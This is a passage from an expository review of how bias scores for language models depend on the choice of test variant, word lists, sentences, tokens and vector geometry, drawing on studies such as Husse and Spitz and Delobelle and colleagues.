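Scores from two tests can be highly correlated but differ in size. On Reddit comments, w-SEAT gives a score further from zero than CEAT in 36 of the 40 cases. BLOOM's scores correlate at 0.95, but their average is 0.15 under w-SEAT and 0.07 under CEAT. This is probably because w-SEAT averages each attribute word over all its comments before calculating d, which removes some noise, while each CEAT draw uses a single comment per word.

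All these correlations are imprecise because each rests on at most eight points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.54 between w-SEAT and CEAT in OPT runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Only seven of the fifteen correlations that Husse and Spitz report for the cosine variants exceed that threshold.

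The eight points are also not independent, since I1 and I2 use the same 24 names and every attribute word in I2 also appears in I1. In BERT, both tests are strongly negative under s-SEAT and strongly positive under w-SEAT. Removing them changes the correlation between these variants from −0.44 to 0.43. Husse and Spitz call the mixed correlations between s-SEAT and w-SEAT unexpected because the methods are so similar, but in BERT the negative correlation comes entirely from these two overlapping tests.

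The paper also recalculates the correlations using only significant scores, which changes some of them dramatically. In OPT, the correlation between s-SEAT and w-SEAT falls from 0.79 to −0.21 because the filter removes C3 and Dis, the two tests with the lowest scores under both variants. The remaining six tests all have fairly high scores, so there is little variation left to correlate.

Keeping only significant scores has the opposite effect on LPBS, the variant based on BERT's word probabilities. Across all eight tests, LPBS correlates at 0.23 with s-SEAT, −0.14 with w-SEAT and −0.12 with CEAT. With significant scores only, its correlations with s-SEAT and CEAT are 0.77 and 0.73, which Husse and Spitz describe as a strong relationship. But only C6, Occ and Dis are significant under LPBS with the full word lists, so each of these two correlations is calculated from only three points. The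 correlations across all eight tests are better evidence, and they show no clear relationship.

### An independent comparison on BERT-type models

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested whether different bias measures agree with each other. They looked only at gender and professions, and mostly used one model, uncased BERT-base. From 30 professions stereotyped as female and 30 stereotyped as male, they drew ten of each at random and repeated this 20 times. Some subsets should contain more bias than others, and two accurate measures should agree on which ones.

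They first compared templates meant to carry no meaning. The results depended heavily on which vector they read from the model. "This is the ___" and "That is the ___" correlated at only 0.55 with the vector of the [CLS] token, which s-SEAT uses for BERT, but at 0.97 with the vector of the tested word. Over all 28 pairs of the eight templates from May and colleagues, the correlation averages 0.28 for the [CLS] vector and 0.67 for the word's vector.

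The choice of template affects results even with the word's vector. Using that vector, "There is the ___" and "The ___ is here" correlated at just 0.06, so the two sentences gave almost unrelated rankings of the same subsets. Still, the large difference in the averages is good evidence for preferring word vectors, and it fits the scores from Husse and Spitz, where the sentence variants have more reversed signs.

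The design is also demanding because all the subsets come from the same 60 professions. Their true levels of bias may differ only slightly, in which case a little noise can change their order. A test that does badly here could still distinguish a strongly biased model from a nearly neutral one.

Delobelle and colleagues then held the templates fixed and compared ways of representing a word. The [CLS] vector and the vector of the word's first token, which Tan and Celis used, correlated at 0.45 in the published paper but −0.14 in the 2021 preprint, so this estimate is unstable. The first token's vector and the average over all the word's tokens correlated at 0.90 in the published paper and 0.92 in the preprint.

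**Agreement about models.** In their last comparison, they applied complete measures, each with its own templates and word lists, to five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and multilingual BERT. A high correlation here means that two measures agree on which models are more biased. The original sentence test and Tan and Celis's word-level test correlated at 0.81. LPBS correlated negatively with both, at −0.38 and −0.49.

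The 0.81 correlation is compatible with the −0.44 that Husse and Spitz found between s-SEAT and w-SEAT in BERT, because two tests can rank models similarly by overall bias and still differ on which biases are strongest in BERT. In their results, the two variants' averages over the seven social tests also correlate at about 0.8 across ELMo, BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM.

Neither figure is precise. If each model counts as one point, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.81 runs from about −0.25 to 0.99. The five models in the Delobelle comparison are also all encoders of the same type, and DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the measures would agree on left-to-right models such as GPT-2.

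Delobelle and colleagues also compared the measures with bias in practical tasks. In one of these, BiasInBios, a model predicts people's professions from short biographies, and the bias score is the difference in its success rate between men and women. Tan and Celis's test had the strongest correlation with this score, at −0.80. Delobelle and colleagues say they expect negative correlations because a higher BiasInBios score means more bias. This is puzzling, because a higher score on Tan and Celis's test normally means more bias too. Taken literally, the correlation means that models with more stereotyped vectors tended to treat men and women more equally. Unless Delobelle and colleagues scored the test in the opposite direction, this result counts against it.

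### Changing the distance and the average

All the cosine variants keep the original WEAT's cosine similarity and its average over each attribute set. *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings* (Azarpanah and Farhadloo, 2021) varied both. They ran the ten original association tests on GloVe, word2vec, ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2, giving the contextual models each word alone, without a template.

Besides cosine similarity, they used three distances. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between their coordinates. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the spread of the attribute words' vectors, so a gap counts for less in a direction where those vectors vary a lot. For each measure, they replaced the average over an attribute set with the median, minimum or maximum. They also tried taking the smallest difference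 between any word in one attribute set and any word in the other.

The table gives the number of significant tests out of ten for four of the combinations.

| Model | Cosine, average | Euclidean, average | Mahalanobis, average | Mahalanobis, smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| word2vec | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| ELMo | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| BERT | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
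| GPT-2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give nearly the same counts, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. For two vectors of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

so the pair with the higher cosine is always the pair with the smaller distance. The two measures can only rank pairs differently when the vectors have different lengths.

Whether contextual models appear less biased than static ones depends partly on the choice of distance. Azarpanah and Farhadloo find nine significant biases in GloVe and two in GPT with cosine similarity, but three in GloVe and four in GPT with Mahalanobis distance. These counts contradict their statement that every contextual model has fewer significant biases than the static embeddings under any combination.

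Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how hundreds of dimensions vary together, and the attribute sets contain far fewer words than there are dimensions. Azarpanah and Farhadloo added synonyms and used a method designed for sparse data, but the estimate is still bound to be rough. Some effects may therefore have disappeared because of estimation error instead of an absence of bias.

The rule for combining distances also matters. Across all models and distances, the mean effect size was 0.80 with the ordinary average, 0.74 with the median, 0.68 with the minimum and 0.65 with the maximum. In GPT, two of the race tests were not significant with the average cosine but became significant with the median. The smallest-difference rule gave 0.39, as expected, because two attribute sets of 25 words form 625 pairs, and the two words in at least one pair will usually be almost equally close to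 the target word. Azarpanah and Farhadloo warn that someone could use this rule to claim misleadingly that a model has no bias.

The study reports absolute values, so its results cannot show whether an effect keeps its sign, and a reversed stereotype counts as much as an ordinary one. For example, Caliskan and colleagues published word2vec's age effect (C10) as −0.08, but the study lists it as 0.09. The study shows that the number of detected biases depends on the formula, but two models with the same number could have associations in opposite directions.

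### Cosines or probabilities?

The two main comparisons end with apparently opposite advice. Husse and Spitz recommend cosine-based tests over LPBS where possible, while the abstract of Delobelle and colleagues' paper advises researchers to avoid embedding-based measures.

The evidence against LPBS comes from BERT, where its scores changed with the word lists and it failed C1 with the full lists. Rare words caused another problem when Husse and Spitz combined LPBS with CEAT's sampling of Reddit comments. BERT gave some names probabilities too low for the computer to represent accurately, and five of the eight tests returned no score.

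Husse and Spitz also point out that the cosine tests found more significant biases than LPBS. This is a weaker argument against LPBS than its failure on C1, because a test can find more biases by being more sensitive or by producing more false alarms. But the failure on C1 is evidence only against LPBS, not against probability-based tests in general. Husse and Spitz stress that they had only one such method to test, and the newer RPAM detects the expected associations in GPT-2.

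Delobelle and colleagues base their advice mainly on the disagreements between templates and between vectors. A probability-based test such as LPBS doesn't require choosing a vector, which removes one source of variation. But they did not compare LPBS results across templates and subsets, as they did for the cosine tests when they found the problems, so they have not shown that it is more consistent.

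The paper's conclusion is also milder than its abstract. It recommends using a probability-based measure such as LPBS or DisCo, which checks whether a model completes sentences differently for men and women, together with a word-level embedding test like Tan and Celis's. In the paper's own comparison, Tan and Celis's test correlated at −0.49 with LPBS, so a researcher who followed this advice could easily get opposite rankings of the same models.

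They also recommend testing finished applications, and this part of their advice has broader support. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared measures of bias inside 19 contextual models with measures of bias in applications. The two did not necessarily correlate, even after the paper corrected for mismatched definitions of bias and noise in the test data.

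Both groups favour word vectors over sentence vectors. Husse and Spitz found that word vectors gave larger effects that were more often significant. Anyone comparing model families with a cosine test has good reason to use the tested word's vector and to report each model's C1 score beside the result.

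## How the choice of words, sentences and tokens changes the score

Two research groups can use the same model and test variant and still get different scores because they use different words, sentences or tokens. Husse and Spitz varied these one at a time, and several of the biases they found depend on a single choice.

### Names or group terms

Husse and Spitz ran the race and gender tests twice, once with first names and once with group terms. The gender terms are eight male words, such as "man", "he" and "son", and eight female words, such as "woman", "she" and "daughter". The race terms are fifteen phrases such as "German American" and fifteen such as "Nigerian American". Each cell in the table gives the score with names, followed by the score with terms.

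| Model | Variant | C3: race | C6: gender and career | Occ: gender and occupation | I1: race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | w-SEAT | 0.58 → −0.11 | 1.41 → 0.46 | 1.21 → 1.08 | 0.63 → 0.45 |
| | CEAT | 0.46 → −0.06 | 1.43 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 1.16 | 1.03 → −0.08 |
| BERT | w-SEAT | 0.81 → −0.45 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 1.03 → 0.98 | 1.49 → 0.82 |
| | CEAT | 0.20 → −0.04 | 0.35 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.54 → 0.30 |
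| GPT-2 | w-SEAT | 1.24 → 0.43 | 0.12 → −0.28 | 0.15 → 0.46 | −0.52 → −0.14 |
| | CEAT | 0.25 → −0.15 | 0.03 → −0.03 | −0.02 → 0.15 | 0.48 → −0.54 |
| OPT | w-SEAT | −0.21 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.27 | 0.88 → 1.21 | 1.16 → 0.07 |
| | CEAT | 0.21 → −0.02 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.03 |
| BLOOM | w-SEAT | 0.25 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.04 | −0.09 → 0.04 | 0.64 → 0.55 |
| | CEAT | −0.04 → −0.04 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.21 |

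The race effect nearly disappears when the test uses terms instead of names. With names, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 all had significant positive scores under every cosine variant. With terms, only GPT-2's w-SEAT score is still positive and significant. BERT's score of −0.45 is weak evidence of a reversed bias, because with fifteen phrases on each side, chance would typically move the score by about √(2/15), or 0.37. BERT's drop from 0.81 with names to −0.45 with terms is harder to attribute to chance.

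The terms have their own problems. Most describe people with recent roots in one country, and "African American" is only one of the fifteen phrases on its side, alongside "Egyptian American" and "Cape Verdean American". All the phrases contain the word "American", which makes their vectors more alike, although this alone should not bring d to zero because the formula for d divides by the spread of the scores. Husse and Spitz conclude that no good group terms for race are available and that names remain the best option. C3 is therefore evidence about how models represent certain first names and may not extend to other ways of referring to the same people.

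The link between gender and occupation remains when terms replace names. In ELMo, BERT and OPT, all nine cosine scores on Occ are at least 0.52 with terms, and BERT's CEAT score more than doubles. This link is the best supported of the social biases in those three models because it doesn't depend on a particular set of names.

C6 keeps its sign in the same three models, but its scores are smaller, between 0.17 and 0.55. It uses the same terms as Occ, so the difference must come from how they combine with the attributes. C6 measures closeness to words such as "family", "parent" and "cousin", and male terms such as "brother" and "son" will be close to these because they are family words themselves, whatever the model associates with men. Husse and Spitz recommend group terms for gender because names introduce other biases, but for C6 it would be wise to leave out the kinship words.

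On I1 under CEAT, the effect disappears in ELMo and OPT and reverses in GPT-2. BLOOM's scores are exactly the same with names and with terms on I1 under CEAT (0.21), I2 under CEAT (0.16) and I2 under w-SEAT (0.41). Because the word lists are so different, these matches look more like a copying error than a real result.

### What else a name carries

A first name also hints at a person's age, class and religion, and some names are far more common than others. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) studied the frequency of 3,757 American first names, labelling each by the gender and racial group that most often bears it. In English Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, the median white man's name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. BERT has a single token for 62 percent of the white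 men's names but for only 8 percent of the Black women's names.

They then measured how strongly BERT associated each name with pleasant words. Among the names of Asian, Black and Hispanic people, rarer names tended to have weaker associations (rank correlation 0.49). A test that compares common white names with rarer Black names in BERT may therefore measure frequency as well as race. In GPT-2 the correlation was −0.01, so frequency in this sense is unlikely to explain GPT-2's high race score on the template sentences.

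For women's names in BERT, by contrast, the more common the name, the more strongly the model associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.55). C6 uses very common names, so it may show a larger gender effect than a test with rarer names would.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of four name attributes, including gender, race and popularity, in five open models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave each model a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion", and asked which of two first names fitted better. Gender had the largest effect in four of the five models. Race had the smallest or second smallest effect in all five, and popularity had a larger effect than race in three. The order of the two names mattered more than any of these attributes in most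 models, which chose the name listed first between 2.5 and 22 times as often as the other.

This was a forced choice between names and did not involve vectors, so its results do not apply directly to association tests. They do show that a difference between two lists of names can have several causes at once. The evidence on token counts is mixed. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) links how a model treats a name in a practical task to both the name's demographic associations and its token count, while Bhetwal and colleagues found that token count made little difference.

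Researchers could remove part of the problem by pairing each African American name with a European American name of similar frequency and the same number of tokens. They could also compare rare and common European American names to measure how large a "race" effect frequency alone can produce.

### Different lists for the same concept

The attribute words can matter as much as the names. Two of the original race tests, C4 and C5, use the same names but different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. In Guo and Caliskan's CEAT results, BERT scores 0.47 on C4 and 0.02 on C5, and a second run gives similar scores (0.49 and 0.07). Wolfe and Caliskan's correlation between frequency and pleasantness in BERT also depends on the list. It is 0.49 with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and −0.02 with eight of each. In BERT, then, different reasonable lists of unpleasant words do not all capture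 the same concept.

Antoniak and Mimno had already found this instability in static embeddings. They collected 178 word lists from eighteen well-known papers on bias and showed that the choice of list affects the measurements. In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that study without access to its code. They trained word2vec on newspaper articles, Wikipedia and two sets of book reviews, using twenty random resamples of each.

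They confirmed most of the results. When they measured how close "female" words were to "unpleasantness", the result depended heavily on whose list of female words they used. One list contains "woman", "she" and "her", another includes "empress", "waitress" and "witch", and a third consists of occupations such as "nanny", "nurse" and "librarians". Using the third list to measure stereotypes about women already assumes a stereotype, because it treats these occupations as female.

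The reproduction also measured how well two lists can be told apart. It ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction from one list's average vector to the other's. The pair's "coherence" is the gap between the two lists' average ranks, and a value near 1 means that the lists are at opposite ends of the ranking.

| First list | Second list | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Career words | Family words | 0.999 |
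| Male words such as "brother" and "father" | Female words such as "sister" and "mother" | 0.968 |
| Men's names | Women's names | 0.093 |
| Black people's names | White people's names | 0.053 |

The lowest figure is low because those two lists consist of surnames and share some of them, including "Harris" and "Robinson". The 0.093 is more troubling, since the lists begin with the same names as C6 ("John", "Paul", "Amy", "Joan"). These vectors were trained on only about seven million words of newspaper text, so they may represent names poorly. Caliskan and colleagues found a large C6 effect in vectors trained on far more text. Still, lists that look clearly different to a reader can be hard to separate in the vectors.

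One of the original claims, that pairs of similar word lists give a less stable bias direction, held for the newspaper and Wikipedia vectors but not for those from the book reviews. A weakness in a word list can therefore appear with one body of text and not with another, so checking the list on only one is not enough.

**Shortened lists.** Researchers sometimes shorten the lists to suit the model. On BERT, Husse and Spitz ran CEAT and a version of LPBS that uses Reddit comments, each with the short, in-vocabulary and full lists they had used for LPBS. A dash means the calculation failed because some probabilities were too small.

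| Test | CEAT: short | CEAT: in vocabulary | CEAT: full | LPBS on Reddit: short | LPBS on Reddit: in vocabulary | LPBS on Reddit: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: flowers and insects | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| C3: race | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | – | – |
| C6: gender and career | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | – | – |
| C9: illness | −0.47 | −0.42 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
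| Occ: gender and occupation | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.25 | – | – |

Both methods give higher scores on C1 with the short list. With the full list, CEAT still detects the link between flowers and pleasantness, but LPBS barely does.

On C3, the short list gives the two methods opposite signs, with 0.91 for LPBS with templates and −0.22 for CEAT. The short list has only "white" on one side and "black" on the other, and in Reddit comments these words often refer to colours. With a single target word on each side, the effect size in each CEAT draw has a fixed magnitude, so the average depends only on how often each sign occurs. A score of −0.22 means "white" scored as more pleasant than "black" in roughly 42 to 45 percent of the draws, depending on which standard deviation the code uses.

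In the middle column, the race effect for CEAT on C3 changed from 0.20 to −0.17 when Husse and Spitz kept only the names in BERT's vocabulary. This suggests that the rare names, which BERT splits into pieces, produce the positive score, and it fits Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that rarer names are less pleasant in BERT. But in the original LPBS study, a cosine test with template sentences also gave a positive score on C3, 1.00, with just five African American names, all of them in BERT's vocabulary. Both results rest on too few names to settle the question.

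### Template sentences or real comments

The table shows the average absolute effect size across the eight tests, first with template sentences and then with Reddit comments. The averages come from the scores Husse and Spitz published.

| Model | s-SEAT | w-SEAT | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.96 → 1.27 | 0.71 → 1.03 |
| BERT | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.57 | 0.72 → 0.38 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 → 0.04 | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.20 |
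| OPT | 0.84 → 0.19 | 0.90 → 0.67 | 0.79 → 0.48 |
| BLOOM | 0.51 → 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.08 |

Using real comments instead of templates weakens the average effect in the four transformers under every variant, but strengthens it in ELMo under both word-level variants. On C6 under CEAT, for example, switching from templates to comments raises ELMo's score from 0.68 to 1.43 and lowers OPT's from 0.84 to 0.26. The switch therefore changes which model appears to have the larger gender effect, from OPT to ELMo, whose score with comments is more than five times OPT's.

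A bare template may preserve more of a word's own association because it affects every word's vector in nearly the same way. In "This is Emily" and "This is Latisha", most of the effect of "This is" cancels out when the test subtracts one group from the other. Comments differ from one another, so they add random variation to the association scores, which increases the standard deviation in the formula for d.

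Suppose that the average association scores of two groups differ by 0.04 and that the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02. The overall standard deviation is then √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028, and d is 1.41. If varied sentences add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the overall figure rises to 0.057 and d falls to 0.70. The gap between the groups is still 0.04. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

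If this account is right, models whose vectors change more with the sentence should show larger losses, which is broadly what Husse and Spitz report. ELMo's vectors change the least with context, and they include a layer that depends only on the word's spelling. But less noise would only explain a small loss, and ELMo's scores go up. Perhaps comments use the words in their usual contexts, which brings out associations that the odd template sentences do not.

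If so, part of the score reflects the content of Reddit comments. If comments that mention "Kevin" differ in content from comments that mention "Donna", a model that represented each comment accurately would show a gender difference. Husse and Spitz note that Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American. Sampling more comments would not solve this, and they found scores of similar size with 100 and with 1,000 comments per word.

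Wolfe and Caliskan used a better control in their study of name frequency. They collected 1,000 comments containing "Taylor", a name common among both men and women, and replaced it with each of the other names, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". Every name therefore appeared in the same natural contexts. They used these sentences to measure how much a name's vector changes with context, but the same method would work for CEAT's target names.

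Wolfe and Caliskan also found that the vectors of rare and split names change less from one comment to the next. In GPT-2's top layer, the average cosine between two vectors of the same name was 0.97 for split names and 0.81 for single-token names. Real comments therefore add different amounts of noise to the two sides of a race test. Wolfe and Caliskan attributed the smaller changes to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned rare names from too few contexts. Part of their evidence was a comparison between layers, but Wolfe (2022) withdrew it in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* after finding a coding error.

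Changing the sentences can also reverse a result. Under w-SEAT, the race effect in OPT changes from −0.21 with templates to 0.45 with comments, while in BLOOM it changes from 0.25 to −0.18. BLOOM therefore scores higher than OPT with templates but lower with comments.

### The word's vector or the sentence's

With Reddit comments, using the sentence's vector instead of the word's removes most of the effect. Under CEAT, the average effect size falls from 1.03 to 0.38 in ELMo, from 0.38 to 0.15 in BERT and from 0.48 to about 0.04 in OPT. In GPT-2, every sentence-level score is within 0.04 of zero. The effect is smaller with the sentence's vector in 36 of the 40 combinations of test and model.

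The likely reason is that the tested word has only a weak effect on the sentence vector. ELMo's sentence vector is an average over all the tokens, so the tested word contributes only a small part of it. In GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, the sentence vector comes from the last token, which may be several words away from the tested word and unrelated to it.

Husse and Spitz's template scores do not support their claim that sentence vectors give lower effect sizes across all tests and methods. With templates, the sentence's vector gives a larger effect than the word's in 15 of 40 cases, including seven of the eight tests in BLOOM. BLOOM's score on C1 is 0.68 with the sentence's vector and 0.16 with the word's, and BERT's score on C6 is 1.05 with the sentence's and 0.47 with the word's. Templates are so short that the sentence's vector still largely represents the tested word.

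The choice of layer also affects the score. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next word, so its top layer loses information about the current word. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore looked for the layer whose pleasantness scores best matched human ratings. In GPT-2 this was the seventh of twelve layers, with a correlation of 0.86, and in BERT it was the ninth, with 0.88. Guo and Caliskan, like Husse and Spitz, used the top layer of both models.

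GPT-2's weak result on flowers and insects may therefore come partly from using the wrong layer, since lower layers clearly encode the pleasantness of words. The layer cannot be the whole explanation, because OPT is also a left-to-right model and scores 0.70 on C1 under CEAT with its top layer. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) later found that eight of the ten original association tests gave more stereotyped results after they separated a word's meaning from other structure in the vectors.

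### The first piece, the last piece or the average

When a model splits a name into several tokens, a researcher can use the first token's vector, the last token's vector, or the average of all the tokens' vectors. Husse and Spitz tried all three and concluded that the choice does not seem to affect the detected biases. That is true of C6 under CEAT, where the names are common and rarely split, but not of I1. The table gives the scores for the first token, the average and the last token, in that order. It omits ELMo, which does not split words.

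| Model | C6, CEAT | I1, CEAT | I1, w-SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.54 / 0.89 | 1.36 / 1.49 / 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.83 / −0.52 / −0.28 |
| OPT | 0.25 / 0.26 / 0.26 | 1.25 / 0.71 / 0.40 | 1.55 / 1.16 / 0.53 |
| BLOOM | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.25 | 1.47 / 0.64 / −0.05 |

When CEAT is run on GPT-2 with the same names, attributes and comments, it finds a very large bias if each word is represented by its first token and none if it is represented by its last. In a left-to-right model like GPT-2, the first token of "Lakisha" represents only a fragment that could begin many words. Names such as "Frank" and "Jack" are probably single tokens, so a first-token test compares whole names in one group with fragments in the other.

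The attribute words in I1 may make this worse. Those for African American women include "bigbutt", "darkskinned" and "unfeminine", which a model is likely to split into several tokens, while those for European American men include "rich", "tall" and "leader", which it probably keeps whole. If the vectors of word fragments resemble one another, split names will lie closer to split attributes, and the test will return a positive score even without a stereotype. Husse and Spitz did not test this explanation. It fits the results for the three left-to-right models, where the first token gives a higher I1 score than the last under both variants, though the difference is negligible for BLOOM under CEAT.

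BERT processes text in both directions, so each token can carry information about the whole name. The choice of token still changes the score, but not consistently. Moving from the first token to the last raises the I1 score from 0.17 to 0.89 under CEAT and lowers it from 1.36 to 0.09 under w-SEAT.

The disability test, Dis, has a similar problem with phrases. In GPT-2, its w-SEAT score is 0.76 with the first token and −0.73 with the last. More than half of the discouraged phrases end in "person" ("a deranged person"), while many of the recommended ones end in the name of a condition ("a person with depression"). With the last token, the test therefore largely compares "person" with words for illnesses, which unsurprisingly lie closer to negative traits.

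The choice of token also explains much of the difference between the replicated CEAT scores and the published ones. Guo and Caliskan used the last token, while Husse and Spitz averaged the tokens in their main results. The next table shows the mean absolute gap to the published scores over the six tests the two studies share, calculated from both papers.

| Token used in the repeat | BERT | GPT-2 |
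|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Last | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For BERT, the repeat agrees well with the original when both use the same token rule. This also helps resolve a contradiction about the method. Husse and Spitz write in their appendix that CEAT uses the first token and w-SEAT the last, but the original papers describe the reverse. For CEAT, the scores clearly support Guo and Caliskan's description, which uses the last token.

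Husse and Spitz blamed the attribute "fried-chicken" for the sign reversal on I1 and I2 in GPT-2. The last-token rule also largely removes this reversal, changing the scores from the published −0.19 and −0.14 to zero. "Fried-chicken" shares its last token with "chicken", the shorter form used in the original study, so the rule makes the two versions of the attribute more alike.

About a third of the remaining gap in GPT-2 comes from C6. Its published score is 0.34, but the repeated test gives 0.02 or 0.03 under all three rules for choosing the token, so the choice of token cannot explain the difference.

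For C6, a researcher can avoid the problem in BERT because all the names are in its vocabulary. This is not possible for I1 and I2, which had no words left when Husse and Spitz reduced the lists to words in BERT's vocabulary.

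## How the geometry of a model's vectors distorts the scores

A bias score can be misleading even when researchers agree on the words, sentences and tokens to use. Every cosine-based test assumes that the angle between two vectors reflects how closely the words are related. Most language models violate this assumption because their vectors point in a narrow range of directions, a property known as anisotropy, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarities.

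The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) show how this happens. Their dot product is 100 and each has a length of √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. All of that similarity comes from the first coordinate. Without it, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

Researchers usually measure anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would be about 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found anisotropy in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer, which represents a word by its spelling alone. In GPT-2 the average cosine was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose to almost 1 in the twelfth, the layer that Guo and Caliskan used, as did Husse and Spitz.

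Newer models have the same problem. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the average cosine in Llama models jumps in the second layer and then falls, so the last layer does not always have the highest average.

### When crowding changes the score

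A high average cosine does not by itself distort an association test. Suppose that "flower" and "pleasant" both have the vector (10, 1, 0), while "insect" and "unpleasant" both have (10, 0, 1). The association score s is then 0.01 for "flower" and −0.01 for "insect". Without the first coordinate, the scores would be 1 and −1. The shared coordinate shrinks both the gap between the scores and their spread a hundredfold, so d does not change.

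For the same reason, one common correction has no effect on these tests. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* subtracts the average cosine of unrelated texts from each similarity. That makes sense when comparing similarities across models, but s is the difference between two average cosines, so subtracting the same constant from both leaves it unchanged.

The large coordinate distorts the scores when its value differs from word to word. The next table describes an invented model with two coordinates, one for how common a word is and one for how pleasant it is.

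| Word | Frequency | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| flower | −3 | 1 |
| insect | 3 | −1 |
| pleasant | 3 | 1 |
| unpleasant | −3 | −1 |

On the pleasantness coordinate alone, "flower" has an s of 2 and "insect" an s of −2, as expected. With both coordinates, the cosine of "flower" is −0.8 with "pleasant" and 0.8 with "unpleasant", so its s is −1.6. The s of "insect" is 1.6. Insects now score as more pleasant than flowers because "insect" and "pleasant" are both common words in this model.

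The same coordinate can also create an effect. If "flower" were (3, 0) and "insect" (−3, 0), neither word would lean towards pleasantness, yet their scores would be 1.90 and −1.90. If frequency varied within each group of target words but not between the groups, it would increase the spread of the scores and pull d towards zero. Anisotropy can therefore make an effect grow, shrink or change sign, depending on how the large coordinates vary within and between the word lists.

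In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the two directions in which static embeddings vary most encode how common a word is. The African American names in race tests are mostly rarer than the European American ones, so part of a race effect could come from a direction that encodes frequency.

In transformers, a few coordinates can dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call them rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. They measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between random tokens, and found that three of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's top layer accounted for 97 percent of it. In the top layer of XLNet, another transformer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

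They also tested whether these coordinates merely add a constant by removing the largest ones, recalculating the cosines and measuring how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained at least 99 percent of the variation for word2vec and GloVe, but only 21 percent for BERT's top layer. For GPT-2's top layer, they explained 23 percent with three removed. The similarity between two words in these layers therefore depends mostly on one to three coordinates.

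The coordinates that dominate the cosine matter much less to the models' word predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero, the largest changes in predictions came from other coordinates, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates, called rogue dimensions, were strongly related to a token's position in the text and to punctuation.

The link with position could help explain why effects in the four transformers are weaker with Reddit comments than with templates. Nearly every tested word appears in the same place in the template sentences but can appear anywhere in a comment, so a coordinate that tracks position would be almost constant across templates and add noise across comments. Nobody has tested this on the five models.

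Rogue dimensions also undermine Guo and Caliskan's explanation of why GPT-2 ranked as the least biased model. Their explanation relied on Ethayarajh's measurements of how strongly vectors change with context. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated his analysis without the rogue dimensions and found that it was extremely sensitive to them.

### Whitening the vectors

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct the vectors before running the test. Their method, ZCA whitening (short for zero-phase component analysis), rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. It works as follows:

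1. Collect a large reference sample of vectors from the model. They used up to 100,000 vocabulary words for static embeddings and up to 100,000 sentences for the other models, all from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Calculate the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
3. Split the covariance matrix into directions and variances, Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each.
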